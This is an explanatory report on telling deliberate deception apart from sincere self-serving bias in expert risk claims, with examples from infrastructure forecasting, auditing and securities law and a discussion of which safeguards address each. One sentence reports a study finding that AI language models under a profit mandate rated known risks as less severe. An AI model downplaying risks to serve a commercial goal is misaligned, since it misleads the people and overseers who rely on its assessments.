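# Safeguards against deliberate deception and against sincere self-serving bias in expert risk claims

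## How does deliberate deception differ from sincere self-serving bias?

A risk claim is a statement about how dangerous a product or system is, or how well someone is managing the danger. Many risk claims about drugs, aircraft, power stations and AI systems come from experts who work for, or take fees from, the companies that make these products. These experts usually know the product best, but they also tend to have a stake in the answer, because it can affect their pay, company shares, professional standing or next contract.

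An expert with a stake can understate a risk through deliberate deception or sincere self-serving bias. Deliberate deception, also known as strategic misrepresentation, means stating something they do not believe, or hiding something they know, to gain an advantage. An expert with a sincere self-serving bias honestly reports what they believe, but that belief has shifted to favor their own interest.

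Suppose the evidence on some product supports a 10% chance of a serious accident. The engineer in charge of safety believes the chance is 6%, and writes 2% in the report. Both problems are present, and simple arithmetic separates them:

reported risk = what the evidence supports + bias in belief + deliberate distortion of the report

2% = 10% − 4 points − 4 points

"What the evidence supports" here means the figure that a competent assessor with no stake would reach with ordinary diligence. In many fields that figure is very uncertain, and disinterested experts may disagree over whether it is 5% or 15%. The formula is therefore useful for distinguishing two errors that a reader of the report sees only as a sum, but not for measuring them.

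### Lies, misleading truths and honest falsehoods

Under the most widely accepted definition of lying in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a person lies by telling someone else something they believe is false, intending the listener to believe it. Someone who wrongly but sincerely announces that an enemy has weapons of mass destruction has therefore not lied. The statement also does not have to be false to be a lie. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. The prisoner believes this is untrue, so he has lied, even though the comrade turns out to be there. Likewise, the engineer who reports 2% while believing 6% is lying even if later research shows that 2% was right.

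Deliberate deception includes more than knowing falsehoods, which are statements that their maker knew to be false when making them. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Mary's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her former boyfriend that week. She answers that her former boyfriend has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. Philosophers call such a misleading truth a palter. A company does much the same when it answers a question about a failed safety test by listing the tests its product passed. Under the standard definition of lying, nobody can lie by omission, though some philosophers disagree. For risk claims, palters and strategic silences both belong with deception, because the speaker knows the truth and intends to keep the audience from knowing it.

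### Honest error and bad luck

Experts also get things wrong without wanting any particular answer. In *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009) sorted the causes of bad forecasts into delusion (or honest mistake), deception, and bad luck. Their "delusion" category includes both motivated and unmotivated errors, which this report needs to separate.

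An experiment on experienced estate agents clearly shows error without an obvious motive. Each agent visited a house and received a ten-page booklet about it. The booklets differed only in the listing price, which the researchers had randomly raised or lowered by up to 11%. The agents' valuations rose and fell with the listing price, but the agents insisted that it had played no part.

*Mindful Economics* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) gives three marks that distinguish motivated belief from a plain failure of reasoning. First, the errors lean in the direction that serves the person's stake. Second, people protecting a belief get angry at further data, which people who are merely confused would welcome. Third, stronger reasoning skills can make the errors more common. In studies the paper cites, the people who scored highest on tests of numeracy and reflective thinking made fewer self-serving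 errors on neutral questions but more on charged ones such as climate change and gun control. Those were political questions put to members of the public, so the result applies to technical risk assessment only by analogy. Still, it gives no reason to expect that cleverness alone will correct a motivated error.

Managers typically explain a poor outcome as bad luck, according to Flyvbjerg and colleagues. Bad luck has nothing to do with anyone's judgment. A 10% risk comes to pass one time in ten, so an accident does not by itself show that the person who said 10% was wrong. A clean record also does not show that the person who said 2% was right. If each of twenty comparable and independent products had a 10% chance of an accident, there would still be about a 12% chance of seeing no accident at all (0.9^20). For rare disasters and new technologies, outcomes come too slowly to establish who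 misjudged what.

### How a stake bends belief

People cannot simply choose to believe what suits them. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, proposed that someone who wants a conclusion tries to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and accepts the conclusion only if the case holds together. But the wish has already influenced which memories and rules of inference come to mind. The person does not notice this influence, and so keeps what Kunda calls an "illusion of objectivity". Epley and Gilovich (2016), in *The Mechanics of Motivated Reasoning*, likewise qualify the saying that people believe what they want to believe.

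People can shift their beliefs only as far as they can make a plausible case for the new ones. In one set of experiments that Kunda reviews, researchers persuaded extraverts and introverts that one trait or the other was good for success. Both groups shifted their self-descriptions toward the favoured trait, but the extraverts still described themselves as much more extraverted than the introverts did. By the same reasoning, an engineer whose evidence points to a 10% risk might drift to 6% but would struggle to believe one in a million. An estimate can drift further when the evidence is thin.

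Sincere self-serving bias can begin with the search for evidence. Bénabou and Tirole point to people at risk of Huntington's disease who refuse a free and accurate test. They also describe an experiment in which people took part of an IQ test and were paid two months later for accurately recalling how they had done. Subjects were six times as likely to remember a wrong answer as right as they were to remember a right answer as wrong. When shown questions they had never seen before, 56% "remembered" answering them correctly. In a safety assessment, the same bias can affect which past incidents people recall, which tests they commission, and when they stop searching.

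The definitions are hard to apply when an engineer avoids running a test. The engineer has no result to conceal and may sincerely believe the 6% figure, but may also have chosen not to find out. This is bias under the formula, because a diligent assessor without a stake would have run the test. It is closer to deception if the engineer already suspects the result and wants to keep it from others.

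People scrutinize the evidence they receive more closely when it is unwelcome. Moore and Loewenstein (2004), in *Self-Interest, Automaticity, and the Psychology of Conflict of Interest*, cite the psychologist Thomas Gilovich's formula that people ask "Can I believe it?" of a welcome claim and "Must I believe it?" of an unwelcome one. Suppose the product fails in ten of 100 trial runs. The engineer examines the ten failures closely and finds a sound reason to discard four of them, perhaps a faulty sensor or an unrealistic load. That leaves six failures in 96 runs, or about 6%. If the engineer had examined the 90 successes just as closely and discarded the same share, 36 of them, there would be six failures in 60 runs, which is 10% again. Each exclusion was defensible, so a reviewer who checks only the discarded runs will find nothing wrong.

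Measured reactions to good and bad news are similarly lopsided. In a study that Bénabou and Tirole report, college students estimated the average earnings of graduates and then saw the true figures. They raised the forecast of their own income by $347 for each $1,000 they had guessed too low, but cut it by only $159 for each $1,000 they had guessed too high.

Bias can also affect how people interpret ambiguous data. After the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, investigators found that NASA staff had reinterpreted signs of poor performance as acceptable and had come to treat each worsening anomaly as normal. Vague terms make this easier. Kunda cites research in which people rated themselves above average mostly on loosely defined traits, and did so less when the researchers supplied a specific definition. Phrases such as "adequately controlled" or "acceptable risk" are similarly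 open to interpretation. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) reports a similar effect in AI language models, which identified the same risks as before when working under a profit mandate but rated them less severe.

Moore and Loewenstein argue that self-interest acts on judgment automatically and often outside awareness, whereas thinking about professional duty takes effort. If so, good intentions and awareness of the problem are both weak defences. In Bénabou and Tirole's formal model, a person who knows that they tend to forget bad news can discount their own optimism somewhat, but cannot recover the exact information they lost, so their belief stays too optimistic. Some people inside AI companies acknowledge the influence of self-interest. *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, written by someone about to take equity in the AI company Anthropic, describes a plan to stay financially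 comfortable even if the equity lost value, but still recognises "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives".

In the 1970s, some psychologists argued that every supposed case of motivated reasoning could be explained without motives. For example, someone who expects to succeed because they have succeeded before will reasonably blame a failure on circumstances. Kunda responds by citing experiments in which people argue for something they do not believe and then shift their opinion toward it. The shift occurs only when they feel an arousal that they cannot attribute to something else, which is hard to explain by inference alone.

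Experts who already think a technology is safe are more likely to work on it, so a company's staff could be optimistic even if the job changed no one's mind. Studies that assign stakes at random avoid this problem. Bénabou and Tirole cite a field study of land squatters, some of whom received property rights at random; those who did came to hold more pro-market beliefs than their neighbours. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, traced the self-serving bias in their bargaining experiments to selective evaluation of information. Stakes can therefore change beliefs, but these studies don't show how much of the optimism in any given company comes from that and how much from who chose to work there.

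### When both are present

The same person can be sincere at first and deceptive later. *Executive Overconfidence and the Slippery Slope to Financial Misreporting* (Schrand and Zechman, 2012) examined 49 US companies that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, had acted against for misstating earnings. In 13 cases, the regulator's account fitted the legal standard of fraud from the start. The other 36 began with an optimistic misstatement that was not necessarily intentional. When the hoped-for profits did not appear, executives deliberately misstated earnings by growing amounts to cover the earlier gap.

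Bad luck does not seem to explain the 36 cases, because firms of similar size in the same industries saw similar changes in their underlying earnings. This suggests that the misreporting firms had been more optimistic to begin with. However, Schrand and Zechman inferred states of mind from the regulator's documents, and they allow that some of the first misstatements were small deliberate ones. When they tested whether the optimism was linked to overconfident executives, the results were mixed in this sample and clearer in two larger ones.

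People can also come to believe a statement they first made insincerely. In a classic experiment that Kunda recounts, subjects told someone that a dull task had been very enjoyable. Afterwards they rated it mildly positive, at 1.35 on a scale that ran up to 5, although the starting attitude had been slightly negative. Similarly, an engineer who believes a risk is 6% but keeps writing 2% may in time stop believing the higher figure.

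Organisations mix deception and sincere bias more thoroughly, because many people handle each risk figure. A planner quoted by Flyvbjerg and colleagues said that planners often know a budget is too low but find it difficult to tell the politicians. A junior analyst may knowingly shade the number while the executive who signs the report believes it. The opposite also happens, when staff produce a sincere but optimistic estimate and someone above them knowingly lowers it further. Bénabou and Tirole conclude that most organisational failures involve both bad beliefs and bad incentives.

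Outsiders usually can't tell how much of a claim is deception and how much is sincere bias. An expert who reports a 2% risk when the evidence supports 10% could honestly believe 2%, could be lying while privately accepting 10%, or could be like the engineer in the example. When the company building the Channel Tunnel went public in 1987, it told investors that 10% would be a reasonable allowance for unforeseen costs, and the real cost came to double the forecast. The 10% figure doesn't show what the company believed. Private records sometimes do show what experts believed. During the stock-market boom around 2000, some analysts recommended shares to the public that they were selling themselves, and Moore and Loewenstein note that emails to colleagues exposed them. A sincerely biased expert leaves no such evidence, because their private messages match their public claims, but a careful liar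 may leave none either.

### What a remedy can change

A perfectly enforced penalty for lying would make the engineer report 6% instead of 2%. It could not raise the figure further, because the engineer believes the risk is 6%. Removing only the bias would raise the engineer's belief to 10%, but the engineer could still publish 2%, which would then be a bigger lie.

| Situation | Evidence supports | Expert believes | Expert reports |
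|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 10% | 6% | 2% |
| Perfect penalty for knowing falsehood | 10% | 6% | 6% |
| Bias removed, no penalty | 10% | 10% | anything up to 10%, including 2% |
| Bias removed and perfect penalty | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Safeguards therefore fall into two groups. The first addresses gaps between what experts believe and what they report. It includes discovery (the legal power to compel an opponent to hand over documents and give testimony), liability for harm, protection for whistleblowers, and penalties for knowing falsehood. The second addresses gaps between the evidence and what experts believe. It includes independent evaluators who do not profit from the result, adversarial review by people whose task is to find flaws in a claim, and structural separation, which means arranging who judges, who appoints the judges and who pays them so that they have no stake in the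 answer.

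## Why match the safeguard to the cause of the false claim?

The case for matching safeguards to causes comes mainly from research on planners who forecast the cost and use of new roads and railways, and on auditors who check companies' accounts. Both groups often make errors that suit the people who pay them. Researchers in both fields argue that a remedy aimed at the wrong cause will fail. Those who study planners mostly suspect deception, while those who study auditors mostly suspect sincere bias.

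### Delusion and deception in infrastructure

The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg makes the argument most directly in *Survival of the Un-fittest* (2009). He argues that better forecasting methods will help project managers who want accurate forecasts, but not those who want optimistic ones to get their projects approved, unless incentives are first changed to reward honesty and penalize deception. Flyvbjerg had made the same complaint in *Delusions of Success* (2003), a comment on advice to executives by Dan Lovallo and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. He wrote that their remedy for overoptimism would appeal to executives who wanted to be right, but that those who were deliberately falsifying figures had little reason to accept it.

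Lovallo, Flyvbjerg and Massimo Garbuio later combined the two explanations in a 2009 paper. They use two features of the forecaster's situation to predict which problem will arise. The first is whether the forecaster's incentives match those of the people who rely on the forecast. The second is whether the forecaster can learn from experience, which requires facing similar problems often and getting quick, clear feedback.

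| | Good chances to learn | Poor chances to learn |
|---|---|---|
| **Incentives aligned** | Few errors (weather forecasts) | Delusion (business start-ups) |
| **Incentives misaligned** | Deception (release dates for computer games) | Delusion and deception (one-off concert halls and stadiums) |

Meteorologists have no reason to lie, and they soon see whether it rained. Entrepreneurs who own most of their company would bear the cost of their mistakes, yet a third of them consider success certain, even though more than 80% of such ventures fail. Companies that release many computer games should know how long a game takes to make, but they keep trying to draw buyers away from competitors' products by announcing release dates that they then miss.

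Rail and road projects provide the main real-world comparison. Rail promoters typically compete for grants from a limited national budget, so they gain by making their project look cheap and popular. Road money usually comes as a block grant to a highway agency, and individual roads do not compete directly for it. On average, cost overruns are twice as large for rail as for roads.

Forecasts of use differ even more. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2005) compared forecasts with first-year traffic on 27 rail and 183 road projects in 14 countries. Rail traffic averaged 51% below the forecast, excluding two unusual German lines, while road traffic averaged 9.5% above it. Traffic was more than 20% below the forecast on 21% of roads and more than 20% above it on 28%.

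The same researchers gathered the stated causes of inaccurate traffic forecasts for 234 projects. Deliberately slanted forecasts were given as a main cause in 25% of the rail projects and in none of the road projects. This fits the theory, but only 26 of the projects were rail, so 25% is six or seven cases. Road planners also get more practice, because countries build more roads than railways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of incentives. Stated causes are also a poor guide to sincere bias. Forecasters rarely name optimism as a main cause, and Flyvbjerg accepts that this could be because they are unaware of it.

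### Two sets of cures

To counter deception, Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend changing the incentives behind it. They want the bodies that propose and approve a project to share the cost of overruns. They want private investors to provide at least a third of the capital without a government guarantee, because people risking their own money will check the forecasts. They also recommend rewarding planners for realistic estimates, having outside experts review those estimates, and imposing criminal penalties on the worst offenders. Flyvbjerg would also replace competitive grants with block grants and move cost-benefit analysis from promoters to a more neutral body, such as the finance ministry.

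The main cure for delusion is the outside view, Kahneman's term for predicting a project's outcome from the record of similar projects instead of from its own plan. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells Kahneman's story of a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members estimated that they would need 18 to 30 months. One member, an expert in curriculum development, was then asked about comparable teams and recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years. The team carried on anyway and took eight years. The expert had known the relevant facts but had not used them in the original estimate. Nobody had lied, so a penalty for lying would not have improved the forecast.

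Reference class forecasting turns the outside view into a procedure:

1. Choose a reference class of past projects that is large enough for statistics but similar enough to the new project for a fair comparison.
2. Record how those projects turned out, including the failures, and find the average and the spread.
3. Make an intuitive estimate for the new project.
4. Judge how well such estimates have predicted outcomes before, as a correlation between 0 (not at all) and 1 (perfectly).
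5. Move the intuitive estimate toward the average of the reference class. The lower the correlation, the further it should move.

Suppose planners estimate that a railway will cost $4 billion, similar railways have cost $7 billion on average, and the correlation is 0.6. The corrected estimate is:

$7 billion + 0.6 × ($4 billion − $7 billion) = $5.2 billion

The UK Department for Transport adopted a simpler version in 2004. It adds a percentage, called an uplift, to each cost estimate, based on past overruns for that type of project. The uplift for roads is 15% if the funder accepts an even chance of going over budget, and 32% if the funder accepts only a one-in-five chance. A road with an estimated cost of £100 million would need a budget of £115 million or £132 million. For rail, the uplift at even odds is 40%.

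The first practical use of reference class forecasting was for a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism, giving about £320 million. Based on a reference class of 46 rail projects, the budget would have to be £357 million for an even chance of avoiding an overrun, or £400 million to reduce the risk to one in five.

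Flyvbjerg and colleagues call delusion and deception complementary explanations and say that reference class forecasting helps against both. It uses real outcomes to correct honest optimism and gives funders a figure that does not depend entirely on what the promoter tells them. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) cites a dozen independent evaluations as evidence that the method is more accurate than alternatives.

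The protection against deception is weaker if the promoter runs the procedure. In the railway example, a promoter who claimed a correlation of 0.9 instead of 0.6 would get a corrected estimate of $4.3 billion. With an official uplift, the promoter can't choose the size of the correction but can still submit a lower base estimate. Reducing it by 29% would cancel out a 40% uplift. The UK department therefore also uses financial incentives. It expects local authorities to pay at least half of any cost increase within a set allowance, and all of any increase beyond it.

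The method also depends on data from past cases. Flyvbjerg acknowledges that it can miss extreme outcomes without precedent, and that suitable reference classes are harder to find for unfamiliar technologies.

### Why penalties miss honest auditors

Companies choose and pay the auditors who check their accounts, and can dismiss them. The American profession's code of ethics tells auditors not to "knowingly misrepresent facts". In *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (1997), Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein argue that bias usually enters while auditors are forming a judgment, before they decide what to report, so a threat against misreporting comes too late to correct it. They argue that rules like this one mistakenly assume auditors first reach an unbiased judgment and then decide whether to report it honestly, in which case threats and appeals to conscience could keep them honest.

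Several features of auditing make such bias likely. Accounting standards are often ambiguous enough to support the answer a client wants. A severe opinion immediately hurts people the auditor knows and may lose the auditor the contract, whereas a lenient one may eventually hurt investors whom the auditor can't yet identify.

Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore brought this argument to a wider audience in their 2002 *Harvard Business Review* article "Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits". The energy company Enron had recently collapsed after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved misleading accounts. Congress responded that year with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which increased penalties for fraud and made chief executives and finance chiefs personally liable for inaccurate financial reports.

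Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, objected that these measures mostly addressed deliberate corruption, which they considered the exception. They thought the few structural changes in the act were too weak. For example, it required audit firms to replace the partner leading an audit every five years, but it let companies keep the same firm. It also banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audited, but not tax services.

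Moore and colleagues call the underlying process "moral seduction": pressures to slant a conclusion build up so gradually that most professionals do not notice them. In their example, an auditor lets a borderline accounting practice pass in the first year. In the second year, the client goes slightly further, and the auditor accepts it partly to justify the earlier decision. In the third, the auditor approves a clear violation, hoping the client will soon fix it. By the fourth, both are knowingly covering up what they have done. This hypothetical case resembles the slide into fraud that Schrand and Zechman inferred from real company records. If this pattern is typical, preventing sincere bias early would also prevent some later deception.

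Investigators who look only for deliberate wrongdoing can miss most self-serving bias. When the Securities and Exchange Commission held hearings on auditor independence in 2000, its members looked for an email or memo that proved intentional corruption. Industry representatives replied that there was no evidence consulting work had tainted even one audit. Moore and colleagues consider looking for such proof the wrong test, because sincere bias leaves no incriminating messages.

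They propose five changes to the auditor's position:

- Audit firms should provide no other services.
- A company should hire its auditor for a fixed term, perhaps five years, with no power to dismiss it, and then switch to another firm.
- People involved in an audit should not take jobs with the company they audited.
- Auditors should make their own assessments instead of only approving or rejecting the company's figures.
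- The audit committee of the company's board should choose the auditor, not the managers whose work the auditor will check.

The accounting scholar Joshua Ronen has proposed a market alternative. Companies would buy insurance against lawsuits over inaccurate accounts, and the insurers would hire the auditors. An insurer would have to pay for errors its auditor missed, so it would want an accurate audit. Investors could also judge from the premium how far the insurer trusted the accounts.

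According to Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, the accounting scholar Mark Nelson argued in 2006 for trusting the profession and collecting more data before reforming auditing. They replied that doing nothing was riskier than reform, and that the industry had used arguments like Nelson's to protect a system that was profitable for auditors.

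Nelson's criticism of the data had some merit, since Moore and colleagues themselves say there was only indirect evidence that clients' power to hire and fire auditors reduced audit quality. They describe the findings on consulting fees as controversial and those on changing audit firms as mixed. The psychological experiments made bias plausible, but they did not show how much any reform would reduce it. However, keeping the existing system was also a policy choice, and its defenders had not shown that auditors could stay objective while depending on their clients.

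### Can outsiders tell which cause is at work?

A planner whose client wants a low cost estimate faces much the same pressure as an auditor whose client wants a clean report, but researchers interpret that pressure differently. In *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018) say that optimism explains more when political and organisational pressure is low, and deception explains more when it is high. Moore and colleagues see similar pressure as a cause of sincere bias.

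The infrastructure grid can't settle this disagreement because it links misaligned incentives to deception, although they also cause sincere self-serving bias. It links delusion mainly to poor opportunities to learn, which can cause errors even when the forecaster has no stake in the result. The grid can therefore help identify situations where incentives are likely to cause trouble, but not whether the people in them are lying or have persuaded themselves.

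Flyvbjerg also sees evidence of deception in the fact that cost estimates for transport projects did not become more accurate over 70 years, since honest professionals should have learned from their mistakes. But Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo noted in 2009 that a large project is often a once-in-a-career decision, so executives have little chance to learn. People who benefit from optimism also have less reason to notice that it is mistaken. Persistent errors therefore fit sincere self-serving bias as well as deception.

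Interviews provide better evidence that some planners lie. Flyvbjerg and colleagues quote an interview from the planning scholar Martin Wachs in which a planner admitted repeatedly raising passenger forecasts and lowering cost estimates to satisfy a local politician who wanted a federal grant. When the project turned out badly, the politician blamed the staff for their forecasts. Such confessions show that deception happens but not how common it is, and they would not reveal sincere bias, because a sincerely biased planner believes the forecast.

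Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018) reject the whole framework. In *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, they attack an influential 2002 study by Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl and argue that "error or lie" is a false dichotomy. They attribute cost overruns mainly to complexity and to changes in a project's scope as it develops. They would also measure overruns from the budget at contract signing, not from the earlier decision to build, which generally makes overruns look smaller.

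In their 2018 reply, Flyvbjerg and colleagues say that they never treated delusion and deception as mutually exclusive. They defend measuring cost overruns from the decision to build because they want to know whether decision-makers had accurate information at that point. They also argue that random errors would make overestimates about as common as underestimates, whereas 86% of the 258 projects in the 2002 study went over budget, as did 95% of the 58 Australian projects in one of Love's own studies. They add that planners know projects tend to grow, so the question is why budgets keep failing to allow for it.

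The fact that projects run over budget more often than under is a strong reply to the claim that overruns are just random error, but it does not prove that planners are biased or dishonest. The way governments select projects could also produce this pattern. Suppose every proposed project will really cost £100 million, and honest planners estimate £80 million for half of them and £120 million for the other half. If the government funds only the projects that look cheap, every funded project will go 25% over budget. An uplift based on past overruns would correct those budgets, but a penalty for lying would not.

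Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui present the Edinburgh tram as a failure of reference class forecasting because it cost more than the forecast. Flyvbjerg and colleagues respond that even the more cautious budget had a one-in-five chance of an overrun, and that the planners later went back to conventional estimates. We can't tell from a single project whether those odds were right.

Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui then argued in *On de-bunking 'fake news' in a post truth era* (2019) that the evidence for the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate a project's time and cost, depended on flawed methods. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied again in *On de-bunking "Fake News" in the post-truth era* (2019) that their critics had ignored 13 of the 14 statistical errors Flyvbjerg's group had identified. None of these arguments shows how much of the typical overrun comes from lying and how much from sincere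 bias.

Some errors come from neither deception nor self-serving bias. In *Cost overruns in Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (2010), Cantarelli and colleagues sort the explanations for overruns into technical, economic, psychological and political ones. Danish traffic forecasts are an example of technical error. Road traffic fell during the oil crises of the 1970s, and forecasters adjusted their models as if the change would last. When traffic recovered in the 1980s, they kept using those assumptions. Their forecasts' inaccuracy rose from 3% to 55% in about a decade, as roads carried far more traffic than expected. The forecasters needed better assumptions, which neither a penalty for lying nor the removal of a financial stake would have provided.

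### Choosing safeguards without a diagnosis

The argument for matching safeguards to causes has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker version is that no single type of safeguard deals with every cause, so an institution that relies only on penalties will leave sincere bias in place. Accepting this doesn't require diagnosing individual experts. The stronger version is that a regulator should find out why a particular claim is false and then choose the remedy. That requires knowing the expert's state of mind, which regulators rarely do.

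Traditional theories of law enforcement assume that people break rules after weighing the benefits against the likely punishment. In *The Law of Good People* (2018), the legal scholar Yuval Feldman argues that many ordinary people do wrong without fully recognising it, especially when a rule is vague enough for them to think it doesn't apply to them. Threats have less effect on these people, so regulators should also make rules clearer and change the situations that make wrongdoing easy to excuse. Feldman favours a combination of tools because regulators usually have to deal with both calculating wrongdoers and people who think of themselves as good, without knowing in advance who is who.

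The arguments from infrastructure and auditing suggest how some of these tools should perform:

| Safeguard | Against deception | Against sincere self-serving bias |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for knowing falsehood | Deters if investigators can prove what the expert knew | Does little to change the belief |
| Better method that the expert can choose to use | The expert can ignore or manipulate it | Helps if the expert accepts it |
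| Official correction based on past results | Helps, but the expert can lower the starting estimate | Helps if there are comparable cases |
| Independent reviewer | Helps if the reviewer can get the facts | Helps if the reviewer has no stake |
| Removal of the stake | Removes a reason to lie | Removes a source of bias |

These predictions come from theory, and several still need testing. If they are right, a regulator who cannot identify the cause of a false claim should favour safeguards that work against both deception and sincere bias, such as removing the expert's stake or getting an independent estimate. Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend independent review against deception, although a simple version of the matching argument would reserve it for sincere bias, because a promoter's false figures do less damage if the funder has another source of estimates.

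An independent reviewer still needs accurate information, which someone intent on deception may withhold or falsify. Phar-Mor, an American discount drugstore chain, filed for bankruptcy protection in 1992 after the discovery of a fraud. It had overstated its earnings by $985 million over three years, partly by inflating inventory figures, and its auditors, Coopers & Lybrand, had not detected this. Investors who sued the auditors argued that the partner in charge was under pressure to sell more of the firm's services and had become too close to Phar-Mor's managers. If they were right, harsher penalties for the managers would not have made the partner more sceptical. An auditor with no stake in the client would have had more reason to question the inventory figures, but would still have needed a way to find the true ones.

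## How do discovery, penalties and whistleblowers check people who lie?

Penalties deter lying by making it a bad bargain. For someone who cares only about money, a lie pays when:

gain from the lie > chance of detection × penalty

The penalty here means everything the liar loses if caught, including any gain they have to repay. Suppose the engineer who believes a risk is 6% reports 2%. The lower figure brings the company $50 million in extra profit, but a proven lie costs it $100 million. If investigators caught every such lie, the company would lose $50 million by lying. If they caught one in three, the expected penalty would be only about $33 million, and the company would gain about $17 million on average.

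| Chance of detection | Expected cost of a $100 million penalty | Penalty needed to cancel a $50 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | $100 million | $50 million |
| 1 in 3 | $33 million | $150 million |
| 1 in 10 | $10 million | $500 million |
| 1 in 100 | $1 million | $5 billion |

Lawmakers can't always make up for poor detection by raising the fine. A company worth $300 million cannot pay a $500 million fine. Also, the manager who decides to lie may earn a bonus if the product sells, while the shareholders pay the fine.

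Before a lie leads to a penalty, someone has to notice that the claim is wrong, a regulator or a private litigant has to pursue it, and they usually have to prove that the speaker knew it was wrong. If each of these three steps succeeds half the time, only one lie in eight leads to a penalty.

### What discovery adds

Someone who reads only the safety report sees the 2% figure. To show that the company lied, they need evidence of the 6%. Discovery can provide it by letting an opponent compare the company's emails, drafts and test results with what it told the public.

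Outsiders can't always use discovery. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) notes that a 1995 US law, meant to reduce frivolous lawsuits by investors, required them to have some evidence before they could use it. Investors therefore need signs of fraud before they can see the documents most likely to prove it, and an employee who comes forward may be the only source of such signs. Regulators can demand documents and interview employees with or without a whistleblower (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018, *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*). But they still have to choose which companies to investigate.

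Private records can also make honest disagreement look like deception. Suppose ten engineers estimate a risk at between 1% and 15%, and the company sincerely settles on 2%. In court, an opponent can quote the email containing the 15% estimate as if it showed what the company really believed. Staff who expect this may write less down.

### When does an opinion count as false?

Many risk claims are opinions, such as "we believe the system is safe". The US Supreme Court considered how to treat such statements in *Omnicare, Inc., et al. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, had sold shares to the public. In the registration statement it filed before the sale, the company said it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers,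 and pension funds that had bought the shares sued the company.

The funds relied on Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which makes companies liable for false or misleading registration statements. As SEC Actions' *Omnicare* explains, investors suing under this section do not have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. Sincerity still matters, because a company that says "we believe" is making a claim about its own state of mind. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *In Omnicare, Supreme Court Clarifies the Scope of Liability* (2015), an opinion, even one that turns out to be wrong, is a false statement only if the speaker does not hold it or it contains an untrue supporting fact.

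An honest opinion can still mislead if it leaves out facts about its basis. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council* (2015) describes the omitted facts as ones about what the company knew, or how it looked into the question, that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. The Supreme Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful but has never consulted a lawyer. The company may be sincere, but investors would expect it to have taken legal advice first.

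Suppose the engineer's company files a registration statement that says, "We believe the chance of a serious accident is 2%." The evidence supports 10%. The ruling suggests the following results:

| Facts behind the statement | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| The company believes the risk is 6% | False, because the company does not hold the stated belief |
| The company believes 2% after the kind of testing investors would expect | Neither false nor misleading just because it is wrong |
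| The company believes 2% but has run no tests | Possibly misleading, because investors would assume it had |
| The company believes 2% and adds that all 100 trials succeeded, when ten failed | False, because the supporting fact is untrue |

The company in the third row has not lied about its belief, but it could avoid liability by disclosing that it has run no tests. The rule therefore helps readers judge how far to trust an opinion, even if the opinion does not change.

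Section 11 applies only to registration statements. In most other securities fraud cases, the investor must also prove scienter, a guilty state of mind such as intent or recklessness. This requirement protects people who make honest mistakes, but it also makes liars harder to punish. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) explain that US authorities had trouble prosecuting false accounts before 1977 because they had to prove intent. Congress then required companies to keep accurate books and maintain adequate internal controls, and let the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) act against violations without proving intent. Similar rules for risk claims could require a company to keep complete test records, whatever its managers believed about the danger.

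### How much misconduct stays hidden?

Because nobody can count undetected fraud directly, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated it using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. About a fifth of large US public companies were Andersen clients in 2001. After the Enron scandal, they all had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for any fraud that Andersen had missed. Journalists also examined these companies closely, as did short sellers, who profit when a share price falls.

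The study looked at misconduct that began before the scandal and compared how often it came to light at Andersen's former clients and at other companies. Suppose it came to light at 3% of Andersen's former clients and 1% of the other companies. If both groups had misbehaved equally often, and the extra scrutiny exposed every case at Andersen's former clients, then ordinary scrutiny catches one case in three.

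The real estimates ranged from 29% for securities fraud that auditors detected to 52% for cases in which the SEC took action over accounting. The researchers' best estimate was 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. They calculate that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. Misstated accounts are more common, at 41% of companies, not counting simple clerical errors.

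The method works only if Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. Dyck and colleagues checked eight measures of misconduct or its likelihood from 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that the clients were more dishonest. If the new auditors still missed some fraud, the true detection rate is lower than 33%. It could also be higher, because auditors anxious to avoid another Enron may have treated borderline accounting as misconduct.

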